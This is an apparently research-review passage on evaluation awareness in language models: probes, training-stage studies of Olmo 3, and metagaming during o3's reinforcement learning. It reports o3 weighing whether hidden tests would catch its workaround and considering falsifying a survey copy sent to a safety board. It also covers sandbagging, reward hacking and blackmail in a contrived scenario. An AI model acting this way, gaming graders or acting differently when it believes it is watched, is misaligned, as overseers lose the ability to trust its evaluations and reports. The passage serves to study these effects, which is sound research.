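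Shared underlying traits slow this decay. Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, simulated organisms that always express one form and only sometimes express another. The more the two forms depended on the same traits, the more slowly the occasional form decayed, because selection on the constant form removed mutations that would have damaged both. When the degree of sharing could evolve, it tended to fall, and the occasional form then decayed faster.

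Shared weights have a similar effect in a network. In the two-number example, *a* serves both settings, which is why careful behaviour carried over from tests to other prompts as far as it did. A real network has billions of weights, and how much of its good behaviour depends on shared ones is an empirical question. Unlike bacteria, networks don't accumulate copying errors, so unscored behaviour changes mainly as a side effect of training on something else. Networks also start from human writing. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* counts this as one of the differences from natural selection, since pretraining plausibly gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone rewards it for acting on them. Where later training leaves behaviour unconstrained, those earlier habits, good or bad, may determine what the model does.

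Good training scores alone are therefore weak evidence about behaviour that was not scored. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motives behind it. In the essay's model, training favours whatever patterns of thought cause the behaviour that gets them selected. The essay's author concedes that the model omits how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

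The biologists' test for selection works poorly for networks. Parallel losses in separate populations suggested selection because random mutations would have damaged different abilities in each. But in the two-number example, the gap would appear in every training run simply because the updates divide equally between a and c. A more informative experiment would add scored prompts without the cue and reward care on them. In the example, this raises a and closes an unconstrained gap, which nothing then reopens. A selected gap would tend to return as long as the scores that produced it remained part of training.

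## How language models learn to recognise tests

A language model can learn cues that distinguish tests from ordinary requests without any developer intending it. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token better if it can identify the kind of text. After a question with four lettered options, for example, the next token is probably a letter, whereas a message about a broken printer could continue in many ways.

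A language model could plausibly learn to recognise tests from benchmark formats, or from papers and forum posts in its pretraining text about how people test AI. It could also learn this later, if a developer trains it to imitate answers in which other models remark on being tested. There is some evidence for each of these routes to evaluation awareness.

### Benchmark formats

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from users' opening messages to chatbots. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's internal activations. The two sets of prompts had similar lengths. Devbunova then used another model to rewrite the users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but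 none of the conversational items from a dialogue benchmark. Rewriting the messages in formal academic prose without changing their layout had almost no effect.

A second probe, trained on both formats and both kinds of context, made this mistake on only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised every conversational test item. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn to detect context once format no longer predicts it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all the ordinary messages came from one collection of chats and all the conversational test items came from one benchmark. The second probe may instead have learned what people in each collection tend to write about.

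Models also rely on format when they classify prompts themselves. Nayan and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct scored 0.676 on transcripts of ordinary conversations and evaluations, but only 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts, where format and context vary independently. The best of 32 models scored 0.622 on those prompts.

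Harmful requests seem to provide a different cue from exam questions. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) counted two kinds of remark in the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B: that a prompt looks like a test question, and that someone intends to evaluate the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, the first kind appeared in 34.5% of responses and the second in none. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the figures were 0.5% and 14%. Devbunova's results also suggest a difference, since neither probe classified any HarmBench prompt as a test.

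Each kind of remark appeared in 7.5% to 9.5% of the same model's responses to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. These remarks look like the growth model's false alarms, but some may be correct, because WildChat users sometimes try jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

### Descriptions of how evaluations work

A model can learn what tests look like without having seen the questions in a particular test. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) define evaluation meta-knowledge as knowledge, stored in a model's weights, of the structural traits typical of evaluations. Some of the seven traits they chose concern content, such as harmful requests, ethical dilemmas and conflicting goals. Others are signs of an artificial set-up, such as placeholder text, inconsistent surroundings,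 unusually broad access, or a structure that makes answers easy to check.

They generated about 106 million tokens of synthetic documents describing these traits and trained three models to predict the text. The documents described evaluations but gave no examples of how to answer them. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3 and GLM on random web pages. Their control for Nemotron was a model that other researchers had trained to add type hints (optional notes in Python code) when being evaluated. That training also concerned evaluation, but the behaviour was unrelated to safety.

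The table shows results on three of the benchmarks. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for a model to carry out with tools, StrongREJECT contains harmful requests (here with a jailbreak attached), and Agentic Misalignment contains scenarios in which the model can choose a harmful action.

| Model | Version | Refusals, AgentHarm | Refusals, StrongREJECT | Harmful actions, Agentic Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
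| Nemotron 49B | Original | 9.7% | 38.3% | 39.7% |
| | Type-hints control | 16.5% | 18.6% | 27.3% |
| | Evaluation documents | 30.7% | 55.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | Original | 8.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| | Web-page control | 5.1% | 10.5% | 41.7% |
| | Evaluation documents | 22.7% | 33.9% | 8.8% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | Original | 50.0% | 95.5% | 18.7% |
| | Web-page control | 44.9% | 95.2% | 8.0% |
| | Evaluation documents | 43.4% | 85.8% | 8.3% |

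Training on the documents made Nemotron and Qwen3 much safer on all three benchmarks. Extra training alone can't explain Qwen3's improvement, because training on the web pages made it less safe. GLM is a partial exception, because it refused less often after training on the documents, and its harmful actions fell just as far after training on the web pages. But when it went along with a harmful request, its answers were less harmful than before. Nemotron also refused more of the harmless requests that look harmful, 12.2% instead of 4.5%.

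Most of the effect remained when the model did not mention a test. A judge model checked the written reasoning for signs of recognition, and the researchers excluded every response that showed any. In the remaining responses, the documents raised the refusal rate by an average of 8.9 percentage points in Nemotron and 9.1 in Qwen3. Nemotron was safer on five of six benchmarks and Qwen3 on four. The models may have recognised tests without writing it down, or the documents may have changed how the models responded to certain kinds of prompt without any recognition.

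These measurements all come from safety benchmarks, so they cannot show whether the models became safer only in tests or in ordinary use as well. Documents about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas might teach a model what a safe answer is as well as what a test looks like. One benchmark, Triggers, allows a rough check because it has hypothetical and real versions. If the documents had mainly made models more responsive to test-like framing, refusals should have risen more on the hypothetical version. Nemotron's refusals rose by 8.5 points on the hypothetical version and 0.5 on the real one. But Qwen3's rose by 15 points on both, and GLM's rose only on the real one. For Qwen3 at least, the increase could be explained just as well by the documents teaching the model to be more cautious in general.

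Donnelly and colleagues give more direct evidence that a model can learn a conditional policy from text. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose X100 models add the section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. After training on these documents, Qwen3.5-27B added the sign when it judged that a prompt was a test, and reasoned at length about whether it was being tested. A further round of training reinforced the sign and suppressed that reasoning. The model then added the sign to 90.8% of its MMLU answers and 7.7% of its WildChat answers, even without a prompt identifying it as an X100 model. Ordinary pretraining text is unlikely to describe such a rule as often or as explicitly, so the experiment does not show how much models usually learn this way.

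Developers who exclude benchmark questions from training data still include descriptions of the benchmarks. Deckenbach and colleagues suggest excluding these descriptions too, much as psychologists conceal a study's hypothesis from its participants.

### Imitation and the Olmo 3 checkpoints

Researchers can study when a model begins to remark on tests by using the intermediate versions of Olmo 3, known as checkpoints. The developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released these along with the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages for the base model: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion tokens that deliberately include instructions and written reasoning, and a final stage with long documents. The Think version then goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

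In June 2026, Ram Bharadwaj and Robert Kirk published a study of remarks about tests across these stages. They sampled eight responses to each of 444 safety prompts, mostly harmful requests and jailbreak attempts. The prompts came from the benchmarks Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA (100 each) and AgentHarm (44). A judge model searched the reasoning for passages about whether the situation might be a test.

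Remarks about tests were rare in pretraining. At the last of five checkpoints, about 1.2% of reasoning traces contained one. By then, the model produced reasoning in the requested format 68% of the time, up from zero, so it learned to write out its reasoning well before it began to mention tests regularly.

The finished base model remarked on tests far more often, in about 15% of cases. A commenter on the study asked whether midtraining caused the increase, then ran the missing checkpoints and found that most of it appeared during the long-document stage. This is hard to interpret because about two-thirds of that stage's data is reused from midtraining, according to *OLMo 3 Long-Context Training*, a set of notes on the recipe. Nobody has identified the documents responsible.

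During supervised fine-tuning the rate was high from the first checkpoint measured, at step 1,000, and then drifted down slightly. Imitation is the likely reason for the initial rise. Bharadwaj and Kirk examined 6,735 safety prompts that appear in the data for both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and counted remarks about tests in the training answers:

| Training answers | Model that wrote them | Share with a remark about tests |
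|---|---|---|
| Examples for supervised fine-tuning | DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |
| Chosen answers for preference optimisation | Qwen3-32B | 8% |
| Rejected answers for preference optimisation | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6% |

A model that learns to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on such prompts will learn to mention tests about as often as DeepSeek-R1 does, whether or not the remark affects the answer. The habit thus passes from one developer's model to another's. Removing these remarks from the examples and repeating the training would confirm that they are the cause. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* provides checkpoints from the first 100 steps, which could show how quickly the model learns the habit.

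Over ten checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think model, the rate of remarks about being tested increased about 1.5-fold on average. It increased 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress, whose prompts are more realistic and produced the fewest remarks overall. The rate fell sharply at the preference-optimisation checkpoint and rose again during reinforcement learning. The rates on the five benchmarks tended to rise and fall together, which suggests a general change in the model.

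Imitation can't explain this last rise in the same way, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts. The comparison that prompted the study also points to reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 had the same earlier training stages as Olmo 3 but about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and researchers at the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute had found remarks about tests almost twice as often in the later model. Ai2 has not released the model's attempts from this stage, so Bharadwaj and Kirk could not check which remarks preceded high scores. The next section examines a related rise in OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning.

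### The puzzle about preference optimisation

The model mentioned tests less often after preference optimisation, even though the chosen answers mentioned them five times as often as the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned to make fewer such remarks because even the chosen answers contained fewer than the examples it had imitated earlier.

A commenter objected that preference optimisation doesn't work like that. Suppose that an answer either contains a remark or doesn't, that remarks in chosen and rejected answers occur independently, and that training adjusts only the probability of a remark. If a remark has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). The training loss is then lowest when

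odds after = odds before × (odds in chosen answers / odds in rejected answers)^(1/β)

where β is a positive number that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The rate in the earlier training examples doesn't appear in the formula except through the model's starting odds. With shares of 8% and 1.6%, the ratio in brackets is about 5.3, so the odds should rise whatever the value of β. If β is 1, a model that begins with remarks in 10% of its answers should end up with them in 37%.

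Experiments on a different habit support the commenter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Qwen3-32B does this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Qwen3-32B supplied the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones for the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model, preference optimisation on the full data raised Olmo's rate of abandoning correct answers from 12% to 32%. Training on this pair's answers alone gave 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers gave 0.6%. The training data contained no clear examples of the habit, so Olmo must have picked it up from slight differences across many answers. If remarks about tests spread in the same way, they should have become more common too.

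Preference optimisation may have affected the remarks indirectly, by changing something else in the model. It acts on whole answers, and Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire found it made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, partly because some chosen answers complied where the rejected ones did not. A model that complies readily may spend less of its reasoning on whether the user is testing it. Nobody has yet measured the changes in compliance and in the remarks in the same checkpoints.

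Bharadwaj and Kirk may also have counted remarks in the wrong data. They used the training sets labelled for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the reinforcement-learning checkpoints, and the preference-optimisation checkpoint from which those were trained, belong to the 32-billion-parameter model. Ettinger and colleagues list separate training sets for the two sizes. If remarks are distributed differently in the larger model's preference data, that difference could resolve the puzzle. Repeating the count on that data would be a simple check.

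Another objection was that many of the passages the judge counted are about whether the user is probing the model's limits. That is a reasonable suspicion during a jailbreak attempt, but it is little evidence that the model can recognise a developer's evaluation. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks about a test of the model's abilities from remarks about a test of its boundaries, and finds that Qwen3-32B complies much more often after remarks about abilities. Counting the two kinds separately at each Olmo checkpoint would show whether preference optimisation removed remarks about tests in general or mainly suspicion of users.

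Commenters also worried that different judge models had scored different stages, which would have made the jump at supervised fine-tuning unreliable. The researchers replied that this concern applied to an older draft and that the published comparison used the same judge for every stage.

### What the base model already represents

A model may distinguish tests from ordinary requests long before it writes anything about them. Heidari and colleagues looked for this distinction inside Olmo 3, using a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described the reader as a real user or an AI evaluator. They then applied the probe to WildChat conversations and to prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say something false.

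The probe already separated MASK prompts from WildChat conversations in the base models. Separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the direction in the network's activations that marked the difference. The new direction's cosine similarity with the base model's, where 1 means identical, was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. The directions after all later stages matched almost perfectly, at 0.998 or more. Fine-tuning therefore seems to reshape a distinction that pretraining produced. The prompts and conversations also differ in topic, style and length, so some of the separation may reflect those differences rather than a concept of testing.

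Heidari and colleagues also counted remarks about tests in three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. The table shows these figures alongside the results from the 444 safety prompts.

| Stage | Bharadwaj and Kirk | Heidari and colleagues, 7B model | Heidari and colleagues, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.2% late in pretraining, about 15% in the finished base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | High | 3.7% | 3.4% |
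| Preference optimisation | Sharply lower | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | Rises about 1.5-fold | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The studies agree that remarks are rare in pretraining or the base model's direct answers, more common after supervised fine-tuning, and more common again after reinforcement learning in the larger model. They differ on preference optimisation. Heidari and colleagues found a fall only in the 7-billion-parameter model. The slight rise in the larger model, from about 100 responses in 3,000 to about 115, could easily be chance.

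The prompts may explain much of this. A harmful request more obviously suggests that the user is testing the model's limits than a prompt that presses it to lie does. The judges also applied different standards. Bharadwaj and Kirk's judge counted a response if it could quote any passage in which the model considered the possibility of a test, whereas Heidari and colleagues told theirs to choose the lower category when in doubt. Even so, almost all the responses that Heidari and colleagues' judge flagged after the base stage fell into the category for weak or ambiguous signs. The base models' figures are especially hard to compare because Heidari and colleagues let the base model answer directly, while Bharadwaj and Kirk prompted it to reason first.

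Neither count is a good measure of what a model recognises without mentioning it. In the six models that Heidari and colleagues studied, the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the response would contain a remark about being evaluated, with correlations below 0.19. Recognition and remarks can even move in opposite directions between versions of a model. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, when asked afterwards, identified evaluations 12.5% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous remarks about being evaluated fell from 11% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6.

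### Size, format and instruction tuning

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports results from probes applied to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. The separation between test and deployment prompts increased with model size along a power law, meaning that it grew in proportion to a fixed power of the number of parameters. If evaluation awareness simply grew with size in this way, developers could predict it for models they have not yet built.

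The result depends on several choices. The study left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because their developers might have trained them on benchmark data. In one 20-billion-parameter model, the strength of the signal changed with the template that marks where the user's and the model's turns begin. The researchers also used only the best-scoring layer of each model, and larger models usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score.

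Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within each family and found no relationship between size and AUROC that held across families. In Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and recovered to 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily, from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. When Manek asked the models directly, the smallest Gemma classified 77% of prompts correctly and the largest 50.7%, close to chance. The highest AUROC, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

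Manek also looked for signs that the Qwen models had memorised the benchmark and found none. These checks would not detect broader exposure to writing about AI evaluation, the kind of knowledge that Deckenbach and colleagues added on purpose. Model families differ in pretraining text as well as size, so differences in the text could hide an effect of scale or be mistaken for one.

Nayan and colleagues compared how size and training relate to the ability of 37 models to classify transcripts as tests or deployment. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of only about 0.07 in AUROC. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Switching on extended reasoning made no reliable difference. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people on the same task, and models with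 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to guessing.

Instruction tuning may improve results partly because the task requires answering questions, which base models aren't trained to do. A base model may fail to classify a transcript even if it internally represents whether the transcript comes from a test. Heidari and colleagues avoided this problem by reading Olmo 3's activations directly, and still found that the two kinds of transcript were better separated after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have sharpened the model's internal distinction as well as its ability to report it.

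## How reinforcement learning rewards reasoning about the grader

A model can start to remark on tests more often during reinforcement learning, even though this training gives it no examples to imitate. This is probably because thinking about the grader sometimes raises the model's score.

### From an occasional guess to a habit

Suppose a model has to write a function that averages a list of numbers, and the instructions don't specify what to do with an empty list. The grader is a program that runs the function on several lists, one of them empty, and requires it to return zero for the empty one. Most of the model's attempts crash on the empty list. In a few, the model writes that hidden tests probably include an empty list and probably require zero, and these attempts pass more often.

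Training makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including any reasoning about hidden tests. On the next task, the model is slightly more likely to consider what the grader will check. If that helps again, training strengthens the habit. This can begin without any goal concerning tests, as long as the model learned in pretraining that programs often check code and sometimes uses that knowledge.

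The habit of reasoning about the grader won't grow if the instructions settle every case and the grader checks exactly what they ask for, because a guess then adds nothing. Training also can't strengthen a guess that the model never makes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) demonstrates this with models that choose between a key, which usually works, and a hammer, which is sometimes better. In the main experiments, reinforcement learning taught the models when to switch and closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy. But when the base model rarely switched, training kept rewarding the key and cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half.

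A guess about the grader can lead to good work or to cheating. A model that expects a hidden test with an empty list might write a function that handles empty lists, which also helps users. Or it might write a function that recognises the test lists and returns stored answers. If the grader gives both functions full marks, training strengthens the reasoning behind both.

A small advantage is enough for the habit to spread. Suppose that 2% of a model's attempts include a guess about the grader and that 60% of these succeed, compared with 50% of the others. Suppose also that each round of training changes the share of each style of reasoning according to its average reward:

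new share = old share × average reward of the style / average reward of all attempts

Biologists call this replicator dynamics. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some policy-gradient learning, the kind of reinforcement learning described earlier, takes this form. The share of attempts with a guess rises only from 2% to 2.4% in the first round, but the odds of a guess grow by a fifth every round.

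| Round | Attempts with a guess about the grader | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.502 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.511 |
| 20 | 44% | 0.544 |
| 30 | 83% | 0.583 |

A round in this example doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of real training, so only the shape of the growth matters. Growth is slow while guesses are rare, because few attempts contain one, and fastest when the two styles are about equally common.

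The Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency, separates this kind of growth from other changes in a trait:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w Δz] / w̄

Here z is 1 for an attempt with a guess and 0 for one without, w is the attempt's reward, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much the trait and the reward vary together. In the first round, the covariance term is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.1 / 0.502, or about 0.004, which accounts for the whole rise. The other term, which the example sets to zero, covers changes that occur as the trait passes from one round to the next. In a real network it would have to include the side effects of training on other tasks. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* warns that the equation is only a form of accounting. The equation divides a change in a trait into parts but doesn't predict which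 traits will earn more reward.

### Metagaming in the training of o3

The best evidence that something like this happens in a large model comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities, such as solving hard problems, before any safety training. They compared versions of the model from different points in this training, using alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and internal OpenAI tests of hard engineering tasks.

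On the alignment evaluations, the model remarked that the situation looked like an alignment test in 20.6% of responses, up from 2%, although the run included no training on alignment tasks. Such remarks stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model had not begun to mention alignment tests everywhere.

The researchers also counted a broader kind of reasoning, which they call metagaming. In tabletop games, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it was given. This counts as metagaming even if the model doesn't decide whether it is in training, a test or deployment, or guesses wrongly about what earns reward. Metagaming rose on both the alignment evaluations and the engineering tasks.

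One alignment evaluation gives the model an impossible programming task and checks whether it falsely claims to have finished. Late in the run, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. A second evaluation has the model fill in a private survey and then send a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The model considered falsifying the copy, then noted the risk that a hidden evaluation might compare it with the original. In a third scenario, which tempts the model to falsify a log, it raised the possibility that another language model might score how believable its output was. It referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same passage, so there may be no clear answer to which of the two it believed it was in.

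In the log scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The increase therefore isn't explained by models writing more and so having more chances to mention a grader.

The increase also does not seem to come from a better ability to recognise tests. When the researchers asked the model whether transcripts came from real use or evaluations, its answers did not improve significantly over this part of training. The model had apparently become more inclined to bring up a distinction it could already draw. This is what the mechanism would produce, because reinforcement can change how often a model uses a pattern of reasoning without adding knowledge.

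A comparison between two versions of a question-answering test gives more specific support. In the original version, which checks for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In the reversed version, they told it that scoring below the same threshold would block deployment. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the original version, under a wide range of definitions.

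If training had only made the model more likely to mention evaluations, its remarks about them should have increased in both versions, since both mention an evaluation, a threshold and deployment. But in the original version, correct answers have an unwelcome consequence and it is unclear what the testers want, while in the reversed version, answering correctly satisfies every demand. The result therefore fits the idea that training strengthens the model's tendency to guess what the grader wants when the task leaves that unclear. It would also fit a model that had become better at noticing conflicts of any kind.

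The model also acted on its guesses, increasingly searching its surroundings for a grader that it assumed was there. It used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and more often to refer to oversight outside the scenario. Finding these terms took extensive reading by hand, so a simple keyword search would have missed part of the increase.

More metagaming did not consistently make the model behave better or worse. In the survey scenario, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it began, and in many alignment evaluations it stayed high or rose. The researchers found no sign that the model had adopted a generally malicious persona. Successful reward hacking (earning reward through a flaw in the grader) remained very rare across the training tasks. If metagaming raised the model's scores, it probably did so mainly by helping with unclear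 requirements, unless the researchers' checks missed much of the cheating.

### After safety training and in ordinary use

OpenAI then gave o3 safety training before releasing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late version from the capabilities run with the released model and found that the change in metagaming differed greatly between scenarios.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released model |
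|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Sandbagging test | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Safety training could leave metagaming in place because a model that has learned to look for the rewarded answer can pass by learning that the rewarded answer is now the honest one. Metagaming almost disappeared in the log scenario. The model may have come to act well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its guesses about what the grader wants. The researchers say they can't yet tell which.

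Metagaming also appeared in ordinary use, but very rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about one in 10,000 sampled conversations within OpenAI with Codex, the company's programming agent, and in about three in 10,000 sampled ChatGPT replies to the public. The figures come from different models and count different units, so they don't show that ChatGPT metagames more than Codex. Both are probably underestimates, because reviewers checked only what an automatic monitor had flagged. The models showed no awareness of being in deployment in any of the confirmed cases.

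The difference from the staged scenarios is very large, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to being tested, because most ordinary requests contain no threshold, safety board or tempting log and so give the model less reason to guess about oversight.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

A model that guesses about the grader may lose its advantage as training goes on. In the example of the two styles, success rates stayed at 60% and 50%, but in practice the model would also get better at the task itself, until it handled empty lists without thinking about hidden tests. This raises the question of why the habit would last.

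Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, proposes an answer in *Physics of RL*. The essay concerns reward-seeking, meaning that a model habitually works out what the grader wants and adapts to it. Meinke sorts attempts into those that use reward-seeking and those that rely on skills specific to the task. The share of reward-seeking attempts grows or shrinks much as in replicator dynamics, but both success rates can improve with practice and both can eventually reach 100%. Three quantities then decide which style wins:

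- The skill gap is the difference between the two success rates at the start.
- Learnability is how fast each style improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much practice on one kind of task helps on another.

On a single kind of task, reward-seeking wins if it starts out sufficiently better than the task-specific skill and that skill doesn't improve too fast. It can also win without that initial advantage if it improves much faster. But a rarely used style gets less practice. If only 2% of attempts use reward-seeking, the task-specific skill gets 49 times as much practice and may catch up.

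Variety changes this if reward-seeking transfers better than task-specific skills do. Suppose that a developer divides a fixed amount of training equally among 20 kinds of task, and that practice on one kind is worth 50% as much on the others for reward-seeking, but only 5% for a task-specific skill. Counting both direct and transferred practice, each kind of task then gets

(1 + 19 × 0.5) / 20 ≈ 53%

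of the practice in reward-seeking that it would have got if the whole training had been on that task. For the task-specific skill the figure is (1 + 19 × 0.05) / 20, or about 10%. A trick for handling empty lists is little use in a chemistry problem, whereas asking what the grader will check may help with both.

In Meinke's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more kinds of task are needed for it to win out over the direct skills. This relation follows a scaling law, in which the number of kinds of task above which reward-seeking wins forms a roughly straight line against its starting rarity when both axes are logarithmic. The result persisted when tasks differed in the model's starting skill, in how fast the model could learn them and in how similar they were to one another. It requires that reward-seeking give an advantage on average and transfer at least as well as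 the direct skills.

Meinke concedes that several assumptions are unrealistic. One is that getting better at solving a task directly does not improve attempts that use reward-seeking. A model that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to write the program, so the two skills must overlap. Meinke expects that allowing for this overlap would make it easier for reward-seeking to outcompete the direct approach. A commenter on the essay suspects the opposite, because if reward-seeking depends on direct skill in every task, it may not be worth the extra effort of learning.

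Another comment points out that the result is not specific to reasoning about graders, since arithmetic also transfers widely and is not reward-seeking. Varied training should favour every broadly useful pattern of reasoning, including many that developers want. Whether it favours reward-seeking depends on whether thinking about graders helps more often than other habits, such as rereading the instructions.

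Meinke also worked on Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by Teun van der Weij, Paul Schindler and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework expresses the training pressures that change a trait's rate, or how common it is, as measurable quantities. The researchers want these measurements to give people a shared basis for comparing and testing qualitative arguments about what training favours, and to help developers tackle the causes of unwanted traits.

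Apollo Research reports that the decomposition held across several training pipelines and models, so it is better tested than Meinke's toy model. But a framework can correctly account for changes in a trait without showing that variety causes them. To test Meinke's hypothesis about variety, researchers would need training runs that differ only in variety. They would have to hold compute fixed, for example, because a developer who adds new tasks may also train for longer, which could increase reward-seeking by itself.

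Meinke thinks existing training runs are too complicated to test the toy model, and suggests building small ones instead. Researchers would first train a model so that reward-seeking occurs fairly often and helps on some tasks. They would then run reinforcement learning on each task separately and measure how far each skill transfers. Finally, they would train on combinations of tasks to see whether reward-seeking becomes dominant from a lower starting rate when there are more tasks.

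### Whether selection caused the rise

The increase in metagaming during o3's training doesn't show that training selected for it. This is clearest for remarks about alignment tests. The run contained no alignment tasks, so no grader ever scored the model's behaviour in scenarios like the survey or the falsified log. The remarks must have increased there as a side effect of training on other tasks. Perhaps training strengthened a general habit of thinking about graders, which led to remarks about alignment when the scenario suggested them. This would explain why such remarks never appeared on the engineering tasks, even though metagaming as a whole increased there.

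The general habit of reasoning about the grader may itself be a side effect. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track traits that training changes even though the reward doesn't target them. A trait can spread because it accompanies something useful, as a neutral gene does when it sits beside a helpful one. Suppose a model mentions the grader in 30% of its careful attempts and 10% of its careless ones. Careful attempts score higher, but the mention itself doesn't affect the score. If training raises the share of careful attempts from 10% to 90%, mentions of the grader rise from 12% to 28% of all attempts. The covariance between mentions and reward is positive throughout, so the Price equation alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the mentions help.

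An experimenter could separate them by removing or inserting a remark about the grader in partly finished reasoning, letting the model continue, and comparing the scores. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't report such a comparison for the training tasks, or whether attempts with metagaming scored higher than others. Their evidence for selection is therefore indirect. It is mainly that the rise occurred, depended on incentives, and recurred in OpenAI's more recent training runs. The recurrence makes chance drift in one run an unlikely explanation.

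A model can also inherit traits from the model that wrote its training examples. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that appear in Google's Gemini after supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in one contrived scenario. Having a different teacher model answer certain small sets of prompts removed these two traits, but leaving those prompts out did not. Such inheritance could explain why a model begins reinforcement learning with some metagaming, and why a later model metagames more than an earlier one. It can't easily explain a rise in metagaming during the run.

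The count of remarks could also rise without any change in how the model reasons, if training led o3 to write down considerations it had previously left out. The model's stable ability to recognise tests is consistent with this.

Højmark and colleagues taught versions of o3 that their grader would reward one thing and that users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training were more likely to choose what the grader would reward. This effect may not be general, since *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find it when applying the method to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. Remarks about tests became more common during reinforcement learning in the largest Olmo model, so such remarks may be able to increase without a matching increase in reward-seeking.

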